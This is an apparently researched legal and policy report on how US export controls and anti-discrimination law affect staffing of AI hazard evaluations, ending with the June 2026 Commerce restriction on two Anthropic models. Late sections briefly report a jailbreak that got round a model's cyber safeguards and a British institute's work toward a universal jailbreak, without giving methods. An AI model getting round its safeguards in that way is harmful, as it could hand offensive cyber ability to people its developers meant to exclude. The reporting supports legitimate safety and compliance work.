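For most employees, the lab would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists such as BIS's Entity List. Anyone who queries unreleased models or runs CBRN or cyber evaluations would also be reviewed for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. The strictest checks would apply to the few people who could disable a model's safeguards or move its weights, the numerical values needed to run a copy of it. For the most sensitive roles, the lab could adapt the government's security clearance guidelines, which consider factors such as foreign influence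 and financial vulnerability. It could also add a detailed questionnaire and continue the checks throughout employment.

The review of substantive contacts comes from section 126.18 of the ITAR, the exemption for staff of foreign organizations, which appears in the eCFR as *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*. In the version in force in June 2026, substantive contacts include regular travel and business relationships, as well as keeping a home in a restricted country, receiving a salary from one, "continued demonstrated allegiance" to one, and recent or continuing contact with its nationals. The employee must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the organization must keep its screening records for five years and show them to DDTC on request.

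The section bars no one for nationality alone, but it is strict on Chinese employees. An employee with substantive contacts in a country under a general policy of denial, such as China, "shall be presumed to raise a risk of diversion" unless DDTC decides otherwise. Read literally, contact with a country's nationals includes phone calls to one's parents. If a lab copied the rule unchanged, most of its Chinese staff would probably fail the review. A lab that wants to judge people by their conduct would need to ask more specific questions, such as whether the contact is with an official or whether money is involved.

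An American lab that uses the test does not get the exemption that comes with it, so the Chinese biologist would still need a BIS license to read the production method. The review could help her get one, because BIS decides such applications by assessing the risk of diversion, and her employer would already have evidence about that risk.

Checks of immigration status show only whether the law requires a license. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder behind a television in one of the company's executive conference rooms in September 2026. The allegations have not been proved. The engineer is a Saudi citizen with U.S. permanent residence, which makes him a U.S. person, so a plan based only on status would have let him read every unclassified transcript. Status checks also depend on honest documents. Anthropic said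 in a Securities and Exchange Commission filing, quoted by Constantin, that it had been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities".

### California's background-check law

Most leading AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background checks. According to Just Security, an employer that uses an investigative report from an outside firm must tell the employee in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and allow the employee to request a copy.

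The right to a copy causes the most difficulty. Lyons (2026) argues in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that the law in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organization, the 2430 Group, helps companies defend against economic espionage. He wants Congress to override the state law.

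According to Just Security, the law does not forbid the checks, so it is too strong to say that it "prevents" them. An employer can commission a report if it accepts that the employee may read it. This may be tolerable for a review of travel, income and business ties, since the employee supplied much of the information. It is a more serious obstacle when the report draws on confidential sources or would reveal to a real spy what the company suspects. The right to a copy also protects innocent employees. A Chinese researcher who is confused with someone of the same name on a military payroll can correct the mistake only if she knows about it.

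The requirements that Just Security describes apply to reports from outside firms, so a lab could avoid them by having its own staff do the review, although other state privacy rules might still apply. Anthropic has recruited people from the American intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that monitor its employees, according to Constantin, and told the *Financial Times* that it vets personnel strictly. A large company can build its own vetting team, but a small testing firm probably can't afford one.

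### Help from the government

Federal agencies could do some of the vetting themselves. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting personnel, along with shared threat intelligence and joint exercises.

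Just Security calls this a pledge, but the wording permits the help without requiring it. The agencies could meet the deadline, which fell in early October 2026, without vetting anyone. The memorandum also states that it creates no enforceable rights, so a company cannot demand assistance.

Just Security suggests that if the agencies did help, they could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about each person's access. The lab would have no counterintelligence report to show the employee. But neither the lab nor the employee could check the reasons for a negative recommendation, and a lab that acted on it might have to defend the decision under discrimination law.

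Government vetting would not remove the need for a license either. The Commerce and State Departments decide on deemed exports, and the memorandum does not direct either of them to form the partnerships. A favorable recommendation from the intelligence agencies might influence BIS or DDTC, but it would not authorize a release.

### An all-U.S.-person core

The most direct way to divide the work is to have a small group of U.S. persons, who need not be citizens, run the test and read the transcripts, while foreign colleagues help write the questions and see the scores. If this works, the company needs no licenses for the transcripts, whatever they contain. For nuclear tests that could produce Restricted Data, members of this group would also need clearances.

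The foreign specialists lose access to the evidence behind the scores. A score of 62% does not show whether the model missed minor details or the steps that matter most. If the model gives a correct answer that is not in the rubric, the American graders may mark it wrong, and the Canadian virologist who would have recognized it as correct never sees it. The loss is greatest when the foreign colleague knows the subject better than anyone on the core team.

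The company can recover some of that expertise because the deemed export rule restricts only what it releases to the Canadian. He can tell the core everything he knows about a subject, as long as the core's questions do not reveal controlled information. The core can also show him any passages that a reviewer has cleared. Paraphrasing a controlled passage does not avoid the rule, because the information is the same.

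Just Security expects a narrower split that keeps mainly Chinese nationals out of these tests, which loses less expertise than excluding every foreign colleague. This split is enough for most biological material under the EAR, but the Canadian and British evaluators would still need authorization for ITAR data. The article gives no example of a lab that has divided its staff this way, so it doesn't show how much the quality of the testing would suffer.

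### Harmless proxy tasks

A team can also replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that requires similar skills, such as growing a low-risk bacterium. Information about the harmless task is normally not export-controlled, so the whole team can read the transcripts, debate the scores and question the model directly. Of the four arrangements, this one makes the most use of foreign members' expertise.

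The weakness of a harmless proxy task is that a model may do well on it and badly on the dangerous task, or the reverse. Someone has to judge how closely the two are related, and the proxy is least informative about steps specific to weapons. A model tested without safeguards may also mention a listed pathogen unprompted, so the lab should log conversations from proxy tests too.

Researchers already use proxies widely. The best evidence that a proxy can work is that models get very similar scores on WMDP's public and private questions, though that result does not extend to long tasks.

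A company could make a similar comparison for its own tests. The mixed team would design and run a proxy, and a few U.S. persons would run a small number of the dangerous tasks on the same models. If the two sets of scores correlated across several models, the company could rely on the proxy for routine testing. The foreign members could see both sets of scores without a license.

### Specialist contractors

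An AI company can hire an outside firm to run the sensitive part of the test and report the results. The company's foreign staff then never see the transcripts, and the company does not need its own experts on every kind of weapon. This may be the only practical choice for nuclear tests, since the company may not employ anyone with the right clearance. AI companies already use such firms, including Deloitte Consulting.

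The same rules apply to any foreign employees of the contractor, so the lab should ask who will read the transcripts and require the contractor to have its own control plan. If the contractor is a foreign firm with permission to hold ITAR data, section 126.18 may let it share unclassified data with regular employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. These employees may be in the United States when they receive the data. Once authorized to receive unclassified ITAR data, a British testing firm could therefore share it with a French biologist on its staff more freely than an American lab could with one of its own.

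Outside testers know less about the model than the people who built it, so they may miss an ability that appears only with the right instructions or tools. Their report may also arrive too late for the lab to ask for more tests. The lab must classify any dangerous answers in the report before its foreign engineers can use them to fix the safeguards.

More outsiders may soon need access. After a meeting with the White House on 3 December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Checking a hazard evaluation properly requires reading some transcripts, so the lab's plan should also cover the auditor's staff.

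### Testing by a government institute

If an American agency tests the model on its own computers, the agency produces the transcripts and decides who reads them. The lab's foreign staff receive no controlled information unless someone shares the details with them. Government testers may also have access to classified weapons information, which would help them judge whether an answer is correct.

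The United States has limited capacity for this work. The Commerce Department's testing center has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). The center has also stopped publishing its research. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency has taken a key role in a new voluntary testing program, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. If the agencies classified their findings, even the lab's American engineers might need a clearance to read them.

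The AI Security Institute in London has more money and already tests American models. Any controlled answer its staff receive from a model in California is an export to Britain. The lab would therefore seldom need a license under the EAR for biological technology, but it would need DDTC's authorization for technical data on biological agents.

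## What penalties follow from sharing too much or excluding too many?

A company that shows a foreign colleague controlled information without authorization risks a fine of up to $1,271,078 per violation, or more if the transaction was very valuable. It can be fined even for an honest mistake. Individuals can go to prison, but only if they knew their conduct was unlawful. A company that hires only U.S. citizens to avoid these risks usually breaks a different law, which protects refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents.

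### The maximum penalties

BIS enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the State Department enforces the ITAR under the Arms Export Control Act.

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Civil maximum per violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Criminal maximum per violation | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison |
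| Intent needed for a civil penalty | None | None |
| Intent needed for a conviction | Willful violation | Willful violation |

The EAR's civil penalty figure comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. The ITAR's comes from a law firm summary, Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025), which also gives a maximum of $127,973 for breaches of Part 810, the Energy Department's nuclear rule. These amounts date from 2025. Agencies normally raise them every January, but a government shutdown interrupted the price data needed for the 2026 increase, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

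For a transcript, the fixed maximums usually matter more than the transaction value, because nobody pays to read it. These maximums apply to each violation, so if four foreign colleagues read one controlled transcript, an agency could charge four violations, with a combined maximum of about $1.5 million under the EAR or $5.1 million under the ITAR.

BIS wants a higher maximum fine. Peters (2026), the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February that the EAR's fines were too low to deter violations. A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act would raise the act's base maximum from $300,000 to $1.2 million and its alternative maximum from two to four times the transaction's value. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44–0 in April 2026, according to WTFVote's page on it. In September, CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets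 Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) described legislation to raise fines as still pending.

Even without the bill, civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. This increase is a poor measure of the risk to an evaluation team, because a few large commercial cases account for much of it. The largest that Peters lists for 2025 is a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems, which sold chip-design technology to companies on the Entity List.

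### Honest mistakes and knowing violations

Civil liability is strict, so the government has to prove that a violation happened but not that anyone was careless. Suppose a qualified U.S. person reads a 300-page transcript, misses one controlled paragraph and clears the file for the Canadian evaluator. The company commits a violation when the evaluator reads that paragraph, even though it followed a sensible procedure. The agencies do consider a company's compliance program when they decide whether to impose a penalty and how large it should be.

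To be criminally liable under the Export Control Reform Act, a person must "willfully" commit, attempt or conspire to commit a violation, or aid and abet one. The Arms Export Control Act also requires willfulness for criminal liability. The reviewer who missed the paragraph has committed no crime, but a manager who knew that the Canadian needed authorization and sent him the file anyway might have.

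A company that discovers a violation can make a voluntary disclosure to the agency. The ITAR strongly encourages disclosure and treats it as a reason for leniency. Under the rule in force before the State Department's 2026 overhaul, a disclosing company had to notify DDTC as soon as it discovered the violation and send a full account within 60 days. The EAR has a similar procedure with a longer deadline. Disclosure is compulsory when ITAR data may have gone to a national of a proscribed country such as China.

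Disclosing a violation often keeps it from becoming a criminal case, but the company may still have to pay. In June 2026, the Justice Department declined to prosecute a company, while BIS reached a settlement with it, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The firm concludes that disclosure and cooperation have "tangible benefits". Law firms have a financial interest in that conclusion because they earn money from preparing disclosures, but DDTC's settlements support it.

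### The Roth case

The best-known prosecution over foreign members of a research team is that of J. Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee. Roth consulted for Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company with an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices that would help control military drones in flight. The contract barred foreign nationals from the project, according to the Sixth Circuit's decision on his appeal, *United States v. Roth* (2011). Roth proposed two graduate students as his assistants anyway, an American and a Chinese national.

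After the company objected, the team divided the work. The American student would handle the controlled data at the company, and the Chinese student would work at the university without it. This arrangement, a simple version of the all-U.S.-person core that an AI company might use, failed. Roth saw no need to shield the Chinese student from the data, and the student eventually got access to the company's weekly reports. An Iranian student also had access to the project's test equipment several times.

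Roth then wanted the Iranian student to take over the Chinese student's role. He told the university's export control officer that the research was in the public domain. She told him that the data were controlled and warned him not to take any of the project's work abroad. In May 2006 Roth flew to China to give lectures, carrying a paper copy of one report, other reports on a flash drive, and a laptop holding a separate proposal that contained controlled Boeing information.

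In September 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, fifteen illegal exports and wire fraud. (The appeal decision lists these 17 counts, although news reports gave 18.) The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. Fox News' *Ex-Professor Gets 4 Years for Passing U.S. Military Secrets* reported that this was the first time the government had used the Arms Export Control Act against sharing data, rather than hardware, with foreigners at a university. Congress doubled the statute's maximum prison term to 20 years in 2010, after his sentencing.

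Two of the appeal court's rulings matter to evaluators. The court held that the ITAR applies to every stage of a military project, so early research is not exempt. Roth had argued that his data weren't controlled because the team planned to test the devices on a civilian aircraft first. The court also held that the government had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the items were on the Munitions List.

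The same standard protects people who make honest mistakes. The trial judge told the jury that it could not convict Roth for merely negligent or accidental conduct, or if he believed in good faith that his conduct was lawful. But Roth had signed a document acknowledging the controls, and the export officer had warned him. An evaluator who shares a transcript after the compliance office has told her not to is in much the same position, while one who relies on a reviewer's written clearance is in a very different one.

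### Corporate settlements

Companies are more likely to face a civil settlement. In October 2024 Precision Castparts, an aerospace manufacturer, agreed to pay $3 million because a subsidiary had shared technical data with its foreign employees. Export Compliance Daily's *Aerospace Parts Maker Fined $3M for Unlicensed Exports to Foreign Employees* (2024) reports that the 46 employees came from Mexico, El Salvador, Honduras, Bhutan, Peru and Burundi. All could lawfully work in the United States. The data concerned tools and wax patterns for casting turbine blades, some for fighter jets.

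The subsidiary, Mold Masters, had not checked whether the people it hired for these jobs were U.S. persons. Precision Castparts bought it in 2018, found the problem in a compliance review and disclosed it in October 2019. The violations continued after the purchase, so the new owner was also liable for them. The subsidiary's records also did not show which employees had seen which data and when. An AI company could avoid this gap by logging access to transcripts.

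The State Department charged the company with 24 violations and suspended $1 million of the penalty on condition that the company spend it on compliance (U.S. Department of State, 2024). At the 2024 rate, the fixed maximum for 24 violations was about $29.7 million, so the company paid roughly a tenth of it. It also had to appoint a special compliance officer, pay for an outside audit and install an automated compliance system. These obligations might burden a small testing firm more than the fine.

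Sharing technical data with a single foreign employee can be enough to bring a penalty. In 2016 Microwave Engineering Corporation, a Massachusetts components maker, paid $100,000 for giving a Chinese employee on an H-1B visa access to such data, according to LexisNexis' *$100K Penalty in AECA, ITAR Violation Settlement* (2016). The company had reported the violation itself.

The State Department's fines can be much larger when the data leave the country. In August 2026 the American subsidiary of BAE Systems, a British defense company, agreed to a $36 million settlement over exports to several countries, including unauthorized technical data sent to Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany. Global Sanctions' *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (2026) reports that DDTC suspended half of the sum. DDTC also chose not to bar the company from ITAR exports, partly because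 the company had disclosed the violations. Since DDTC penalizes unauthorized exports even to allies, an AI company could be fined for sending ITAR data to a testing partner in London without authorization.

### Has anyone paid a penalty over an AI evaluation?

There appears to be no public report of a civil or criminal penalty for releasing controlled information during an AI hazard evaluation. The cases above concern drones, turbine blades and microwave components, and in each, someone could identify the controlled information before it was shared. An agency bringing a case over a model's output would first have to show that the text was controlled, and neither BIS nor DDTC has explained how to do that.

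Violations may have occurred despite the absence of penalties, because agencies close many cases privately. BIS issued 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq. A lab may also have released controlled text without noticing, since few people are qualified to recognize it.

### Helping a weapons program

The EAR restricts U.S. persons from knowingly helping biological or chemical weapons programs, or nuclear explosive or missile programs for certain countries (15 CFR 744.6). This restriction applies even when everyone on the team is American and no controlled information changes hands.

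For this rule, BIS defines "U.S. person" more broadly, to include anyone in the United States. The Canadian evaluator in San Francisco is therefore a U.S. person when BIS asks whether his work supports a weapons program, even though he is a foreign person when he reads a controlled transcript.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that good-faith testing falls outside the rule, though BIS had not confirmed their reading when they wrote in 2025. The rule's wording partly supports this view. The help must go to the design, development or production of a weapon, and nobody is making one in a hazard evaluation. The results go to engineers who use them to strengthen the model's safeguards.

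The phrase "may assist or benefit" creates a difficulty because it does not require proof that the help reached anyone. Good motives alone would not settle the question either, because the EAR defines knowledge broadly. Evaluators have the strongest argument when they keep dangerous results confidential, and a weaker one if they publish a working method that others could use.

A company that wants more certainty can ask BIS for an advisory opinion before the test. A criminal case against a good-faith tester would be difficult because prosecutors would have to prove that she knew her work was unlawful, which a civil case would not require.

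### Why "U.S. citizens only" is usually unlawful

A company that staffs its evaluations only with citizens to avoid these penalties risks violating 8 U.S.C. 1324b. This immigration statute bars employers with four or more employees from discriminating by citizenship status against "protected individuals" in hiring, firing or recruiting for a fee. The export rules borrow this category, which includes most permanent residents. A permanent resident who does not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible generally loses the statute's protection but remains a U.S. person under the export rules.

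The statute makes an exception when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires discrimination by citizenship status. The export rules don't require it, although employers have often assumed they do. Both sets of export rules treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as U.S. persons. A job advertisement for a biological evaluator that says "U.S. citizens only" therefore excludes an Iranian with asylum when export law doesn't require it. If the job requires access to ITAR data and the company doesn't want to apply for licenses, "U.S. persons only" avoids the need for them and fits the statute.

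A company may have a legal basis for a citizens-only rule in nuclear testing that involves Restricted Data, because access requires a clearance and the government normally grants clearances only to citizens. It cannot extend the rule to its biological evaluators merely because they belong to the same team. An employer may also choose a citizen over an equally qualified noncitizen, but this does not let it turn noncitizens away before comparing them.

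In April 2023 the Justice Department issued a fact sheet for employers subject to export rules. It explains that the rules do not require or permit employers to limit jobs to U.S. citizens, or to citizens and permanent residents. It also advises employers to keep the export check separate from Form I-9, on which every new employee proves the right to work. The employee chooses which of the acceptable documents to show for that form. An employer that demands a particular document because of someone's citizenship may be discriminating, even if it wants the document for export purposes.

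General Motors had combined the two checks. The Justice Department found that the company required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before starting work, although it did not need the passport to establish that they were U.S. persons. In a settlement announced the same month as the fact sheet, General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 civil penalty, separate the two checks and train its staff.

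An earlier settlement involved work closer to that of an evaluation team. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 after it misunderstood the ITAR and limited a document-review project containing ITAR data to people who held only U.S. citizenship, excluding noncitizens and dual citizens. An AI company that recruits contractors to read transcripts could make the same mistake by assuming that an American who is also a Chinese citizen needs a license. No license is needed, because a U.S. citizen is a U.S. person regardless of any other citizenship.

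### The SpaceX suit

The Justice Department's most prominent case ended without a ruling on whether the company had broken the law. In August 2023 the department sued SpaceX, alleging that from 2018 to 2022 the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had refused to consider or hire them. The complaint cited public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, who had written in 2020 that U.S. law required at least a green card to work there. The ITAR does not require refugees or people with asylum to have a green card.

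The Justice Department had brought the case before an administrative judge inside the executive branch. SpaceX responded by suing in federal court in Texas, arguing that the Constitution did not allow such judges to decide the case. In November 2023 the court halted the proceeding while it considered this argument. In February 2025, a month after the change of administration and while Musk was advising President Trump, the department moved to drop its complaint permanently.

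No court decided whether SpaceX had discriminated, and the company paid no penalty. The outcome therefore sets no precedent for limiting jobs to citizens and green-card holders. It shows that enforcement depends partly on which administration is in office, although individuals can also file complaints.

### Visa holders have less protection

Section 1324b's citizenship provision does not protect the people whom the deemed export rule affects most. A British biologist on an H-1B visa is not a protected individual, so the provision generally does not stop a company from refusing to hire her because she is not a U.S. person. Some courts have read an older civil rights statute, 42 U.S.C. 1981, as barring private employers from discriminating against noncitizens, which might give her a claim. But a company weighing that uncertain claim against a possible $1.27 million ITAR fine has a strong incentive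 to hire someone else.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act separately bars employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating by national origin. It protects visa holders as well as citizens, and it covers hiring, assignments, and promotions. A company that keeps the Iranian-born permanent resident off an evaluation because of where she was born cannot cite export rules as a defense, because those rules let her read every unclassified transcript.

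Restrictions by current citizenship are harder to judge. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that Title VII does not forbid citizenship discrimination, but that an employer may not use citizenship as a cover for national-origin discrimination. The EAR requires a company to keep a Chinese citizen away from a production method until BIS grants a license, but not from exploit transcripts that License Exception ACE lets him read, so the company would need another reason to withhold those. The safest approach is to tie each restriction to a specific document and the license it requires, and to record the reason before deciding who joins the team.

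## What happened when the Commerce Department restricted two AI models in June 2026?

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a license from the Commerce Department before any foreign person could use two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees and applied regardless of what the models produced. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone. Commerce had never before treated the use of a model as an export. The department lifted the requirement before any court ruled on whether it had the power to impose it.

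### The first letter

On June 2, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), officials would have up to 30 days to look mainly for dangerous cyber capabilities. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

Anthropic showed Fable 5 to the government before releasing it to the public that month. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards that block cyber work. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 itself too dangerous for the public and limited it to selected organizations.

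At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported in Business Standard that, until further notice, Anthropic needed "an individually-validated license" for any export or deemed export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

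That evening Anthropic disabled both models for all users. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described an order to suspend access by "any foreign national", including its own employees. Lutnick's letter instead required a license, which Anthropic could in principle obtain. The letter also used the legal term "foreign person", so it did not stop an Iranian-born employee with a green card from using the models in San Francisco.

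In another respect, the letter was broader than Anthropic's summary because it covered exports to any destination. If using a model counts as an export, an American employee using one on a trip to London apparently needed a license too. Anthropic would have had to know each user's location and immigration status to comply without a shutdown. HSF Kramer notes that the company later changed its privacy policy so it could collect data on citizenship and nationality.

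### What prompted it

Lutnick gave no reason for the requirement, and Commerce declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards.

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the information to an Amazon researcher, and reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it to the administration. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays a similar account and another possible cause. Four days before the letter, the head of red-teaming at Britain's AI Security Institute reported "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Both reports may have influenced officials, but Commerce has not confirmed either.

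Accounts also differ on how serious the weakness was. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, summarize the reported concern as a bypass that let users find previously unknown software flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic says the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It says that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass.

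Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play the problem down, and outsiders cannot check its account because the government has not published the evidence. The quick end to the restriction does not show how serious the problem was either, since Anthropic may have fixed a real weakness or persuaded officials that the problem was minor.

Anthropic also objected to the standard that the letter implied. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one would "halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every developer. The company said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

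### The second letter and the end of the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to share Mythos 5 with its own foreign employees, or with listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

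The second letter did not exempt Fable 5, so for the next four days Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, but still needed a license for Fable 5, the version with safeguards. This makes more sense if Commerce was mainly worried about unknown members of the public, since Mythos 5 went only to organizations that the government had approved. As Reddie quotes it, the exemption depended on a person's employer and did not exclude any nationality, so it would have covered a Chinese engineer at a listed company.

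Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30 after a review of the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic then began restoring access. News Anyway reported on June 24 that Fable 5 had already returned the week before, with nationality checks. That is probably wrong, because Legion, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 over the loss of Fable 5, and the June 26 letter left the model's license requirement in place.

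### A license to use the model

Under the ordinary deemed export rule, a company asks what information a foreign colleague will see and whether it is controlled. The June 12 letter made those questions irrelevant for the two models. A Canadian employee needed a license to have Fable 5 tidy a spreadsheet, even though the answer would have contained no controlled information.

The table compares the two approaches for people who work at an AI company in San Francisco. Its last column follows from Lutnick's wording as Bloomberg reported it, and Commerce has published no guidance on these cases.

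| Situation | Ordinary rule | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian on a work visa asks the model for help with a spreadsheet | No license | License needed |
| The same Canadian runs a harmless proxy test on the model | Normally no license | License needed |
| He reads a saved transcript that reviewers have cleared | No license | Probably no license, because a transcript is not the model |
| He asks the model about producing a listed pathogen | Usually no license, unless an answer contains ITAR data or covers a more tightly controlled toxin | License needed |
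| A permanent resident born in Iran uses the model | No license | No license |

The letter therefore made some of the arrangements that let foreign specialists work on hazard evaluations unworkable. Proxy tasks, for example, avoid controlled information, but evaluators still have to use the model to run them. A core team of U.S. persons could have continued working in the United States while foreign colleagues wrote questions and read cleared transcripts.

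The June 12 letter also affected testing by allied governments. The AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before release. As a foreign government body, it then needed a license to use either model. The second letter probably did not exempt it, since Anthropic described the exempt partners as American.

### The legal grounds

BIS uses an "is-informed" letter to tell one company that it needs a license for particular transactions. BIS does not have to change its published rules first, so it can act within hours. HSF Kramer notes that BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China. A letter binds only the company that receives it and gives other developers little guidance about what would lead BIS to send them one.

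Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, is part of the Export Control Reform Act and lets Commerce impose interim controls on "emerging" or "foundational" technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

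The interim-control power suits a new technology, because Commerce can use it before an item appears on the Commerce Control List. But the power covers technology, and Lutnick did not identify any item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology mentions "models" as a form technology can take, but Mayer Brown points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before models of this kind existed.

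The military intelligence ground is easier to defend on the facts. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give BIS some basis for seeing a risk. But the letter's license requirement applies worldwide, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented on this basis. A rule about intelligence services in particular countries does not obviously justify requiring a license for a Canadian employee in California.

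The letter was also stricter than the EAR's existing rules on cyber information. License Exception ACE lets most foreign employees, including Chinese nationals, read a transcript that explains a working exploit. Lutnick demanded an individually validated license, which appears to have ruled out that exception for the models themselves.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the agency's website when Mayer Brown wrote. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that a cloud provider "is not shipping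 or transmitting" anything controlled to the user.

The deemed export rule supports the same conclusion, because it normally lets a foreign person run a compiled program. Typing questions into a hosted model gives a person even less access to the software than running a program on their own computer.

Congress has also considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. BIS lobbied for it, according to WilmerHale, but it had not become law by November 2026. The lobbying suggests that BIS may doubt it already has this power, though Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that agencies already hold.

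Commerce does not appear to have published a fuller defense of the letter, but others have described reasoning that might support it. Reddie writes that national security officials increasingly see access to an advanced model as a strategically significant transfer in itself. A foreign intelligence service that can use a model to find flaws in American software gains much of the benefit of owning the model, even if the weights never leave the United States. On this view, the older opinions concern ordinary software, such as accounting programs, that does not produce dangerous knowledge on request.

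This is a good argument for controlling access to some models, but a weaker one that current law already does so. The existing rules can treat a model's answer as a release if it gives a foreign user controlled information, but they do not clearly allow Commerce to treat every use of the model as a release just because some answers might be controlled. Mayer Brown suggests more narrowly that BIS was concerned with these models' offensive abilities and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

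In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Companies need a license to supply chips if they know that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to firms based in China and certain other countries. The rule also gives BIS a new power to send is-informed letters, but only for chips and related items. Because the rule concerns the use of hardware, it does not settle whether using a model is an export. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

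### The AI Diffusion Rule exempted employees

Commerce had considered controls on advanced models before and decided against restricting employees in this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the last week of the Biden administration. It created entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List for the weights of the most advanced models, roughly those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It exempted models with published weights.

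BIS explained in the rule's preamble that the main license requirement for weights did "not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports" to employees of certain companies. The exemption covered companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Under this requirement, a Chinese engineer at an American lab could therefore have handled the weights of its best model without a license, but could not have sent them to China.

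The exemption depended on the employer, so it would also have covered the foreign staff of a British testing firm, but not a visiting scientist whose only employer was a Chinese institute. Iranian, Syrian and North Korean employees might still have needed licenses, because the weights were also subject to an anti-terrorism control that the preamble does not include in the exemption.

BIS also wrote in the Diffusion Rule that people around the world could keep using advanced models through applications and programming interfaces, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". It wanted to keep the weights secure while letting other countries benefit from the models. The June 2026 letter was stricter on both points, because it required licenses for employees and applied to people who would never have accessed the weights.

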